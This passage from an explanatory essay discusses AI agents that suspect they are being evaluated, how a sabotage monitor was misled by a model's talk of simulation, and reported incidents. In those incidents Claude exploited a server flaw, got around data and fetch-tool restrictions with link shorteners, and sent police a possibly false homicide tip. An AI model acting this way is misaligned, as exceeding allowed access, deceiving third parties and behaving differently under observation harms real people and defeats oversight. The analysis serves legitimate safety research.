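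That advice corrects the July mistake, and it seems right for safety testing, where wrongly excusing a model is the more dangerous error. As a rule of inference it can go too far, because some models correctly recognise a simulation on good grounds, and their behaviour there may not show what they would do to real people. Good behaviour is also hard to interpret, since a model that behaves well because it suspects a test would look the same in the test as one that doesn't want to cause harm. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better because of improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

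Automated monitors can make the same error as human observers. Anthropic gave the Mythos 5 transcript to a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. It flagged about 1% of the actions, because the talk of a simulation led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. In the research model's transcript, by contrast, the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused, since the actions alone looked like an ordinary exercise.

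### Trying something to see whether it works

Many probes in everyday use are much smaller than a search for the edges of a simulation. An agent may press a button to see what happens, and on a live website this has real effects whatever its reason. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups less serious cases into four categories. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged the impact minimal.

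The categories describe what Claude did but not why. Bypassing a restriction to reach data looks pragmatic, since the agent already knows what it wants. Running a command on a server could also be pragmatic, or it could be a test of whether the flaw exists. The submitted form is the most ambiguous. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, sent a police department a message saying that it might have information about a homicide and had seen someone matching the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

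The message could show that Claude wanted to mislead the police, but Claude could equally have been filling in a form because a task seemed to call for it, or checking that the form worked. The text is some evidence against a check, since people testing a form usually type something that nobody could mistake for a real tip. The blank contact fields are some evidence against a serious attempt to deceive, although someone sending an anonymous tip would also leave them blank.

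The agent's next actions would be more informative. An agent that was testing the form should look at the response and then return to whatever it needed the form for, while one that wanted the tip to have an effect would have no reason to stop after sending one. A researcher could test this directly with the replay method by adding a note confirming that the form worked. If Claude then left the form alone, it was probably checking. If it sent the tip anyway, it had some other reason.
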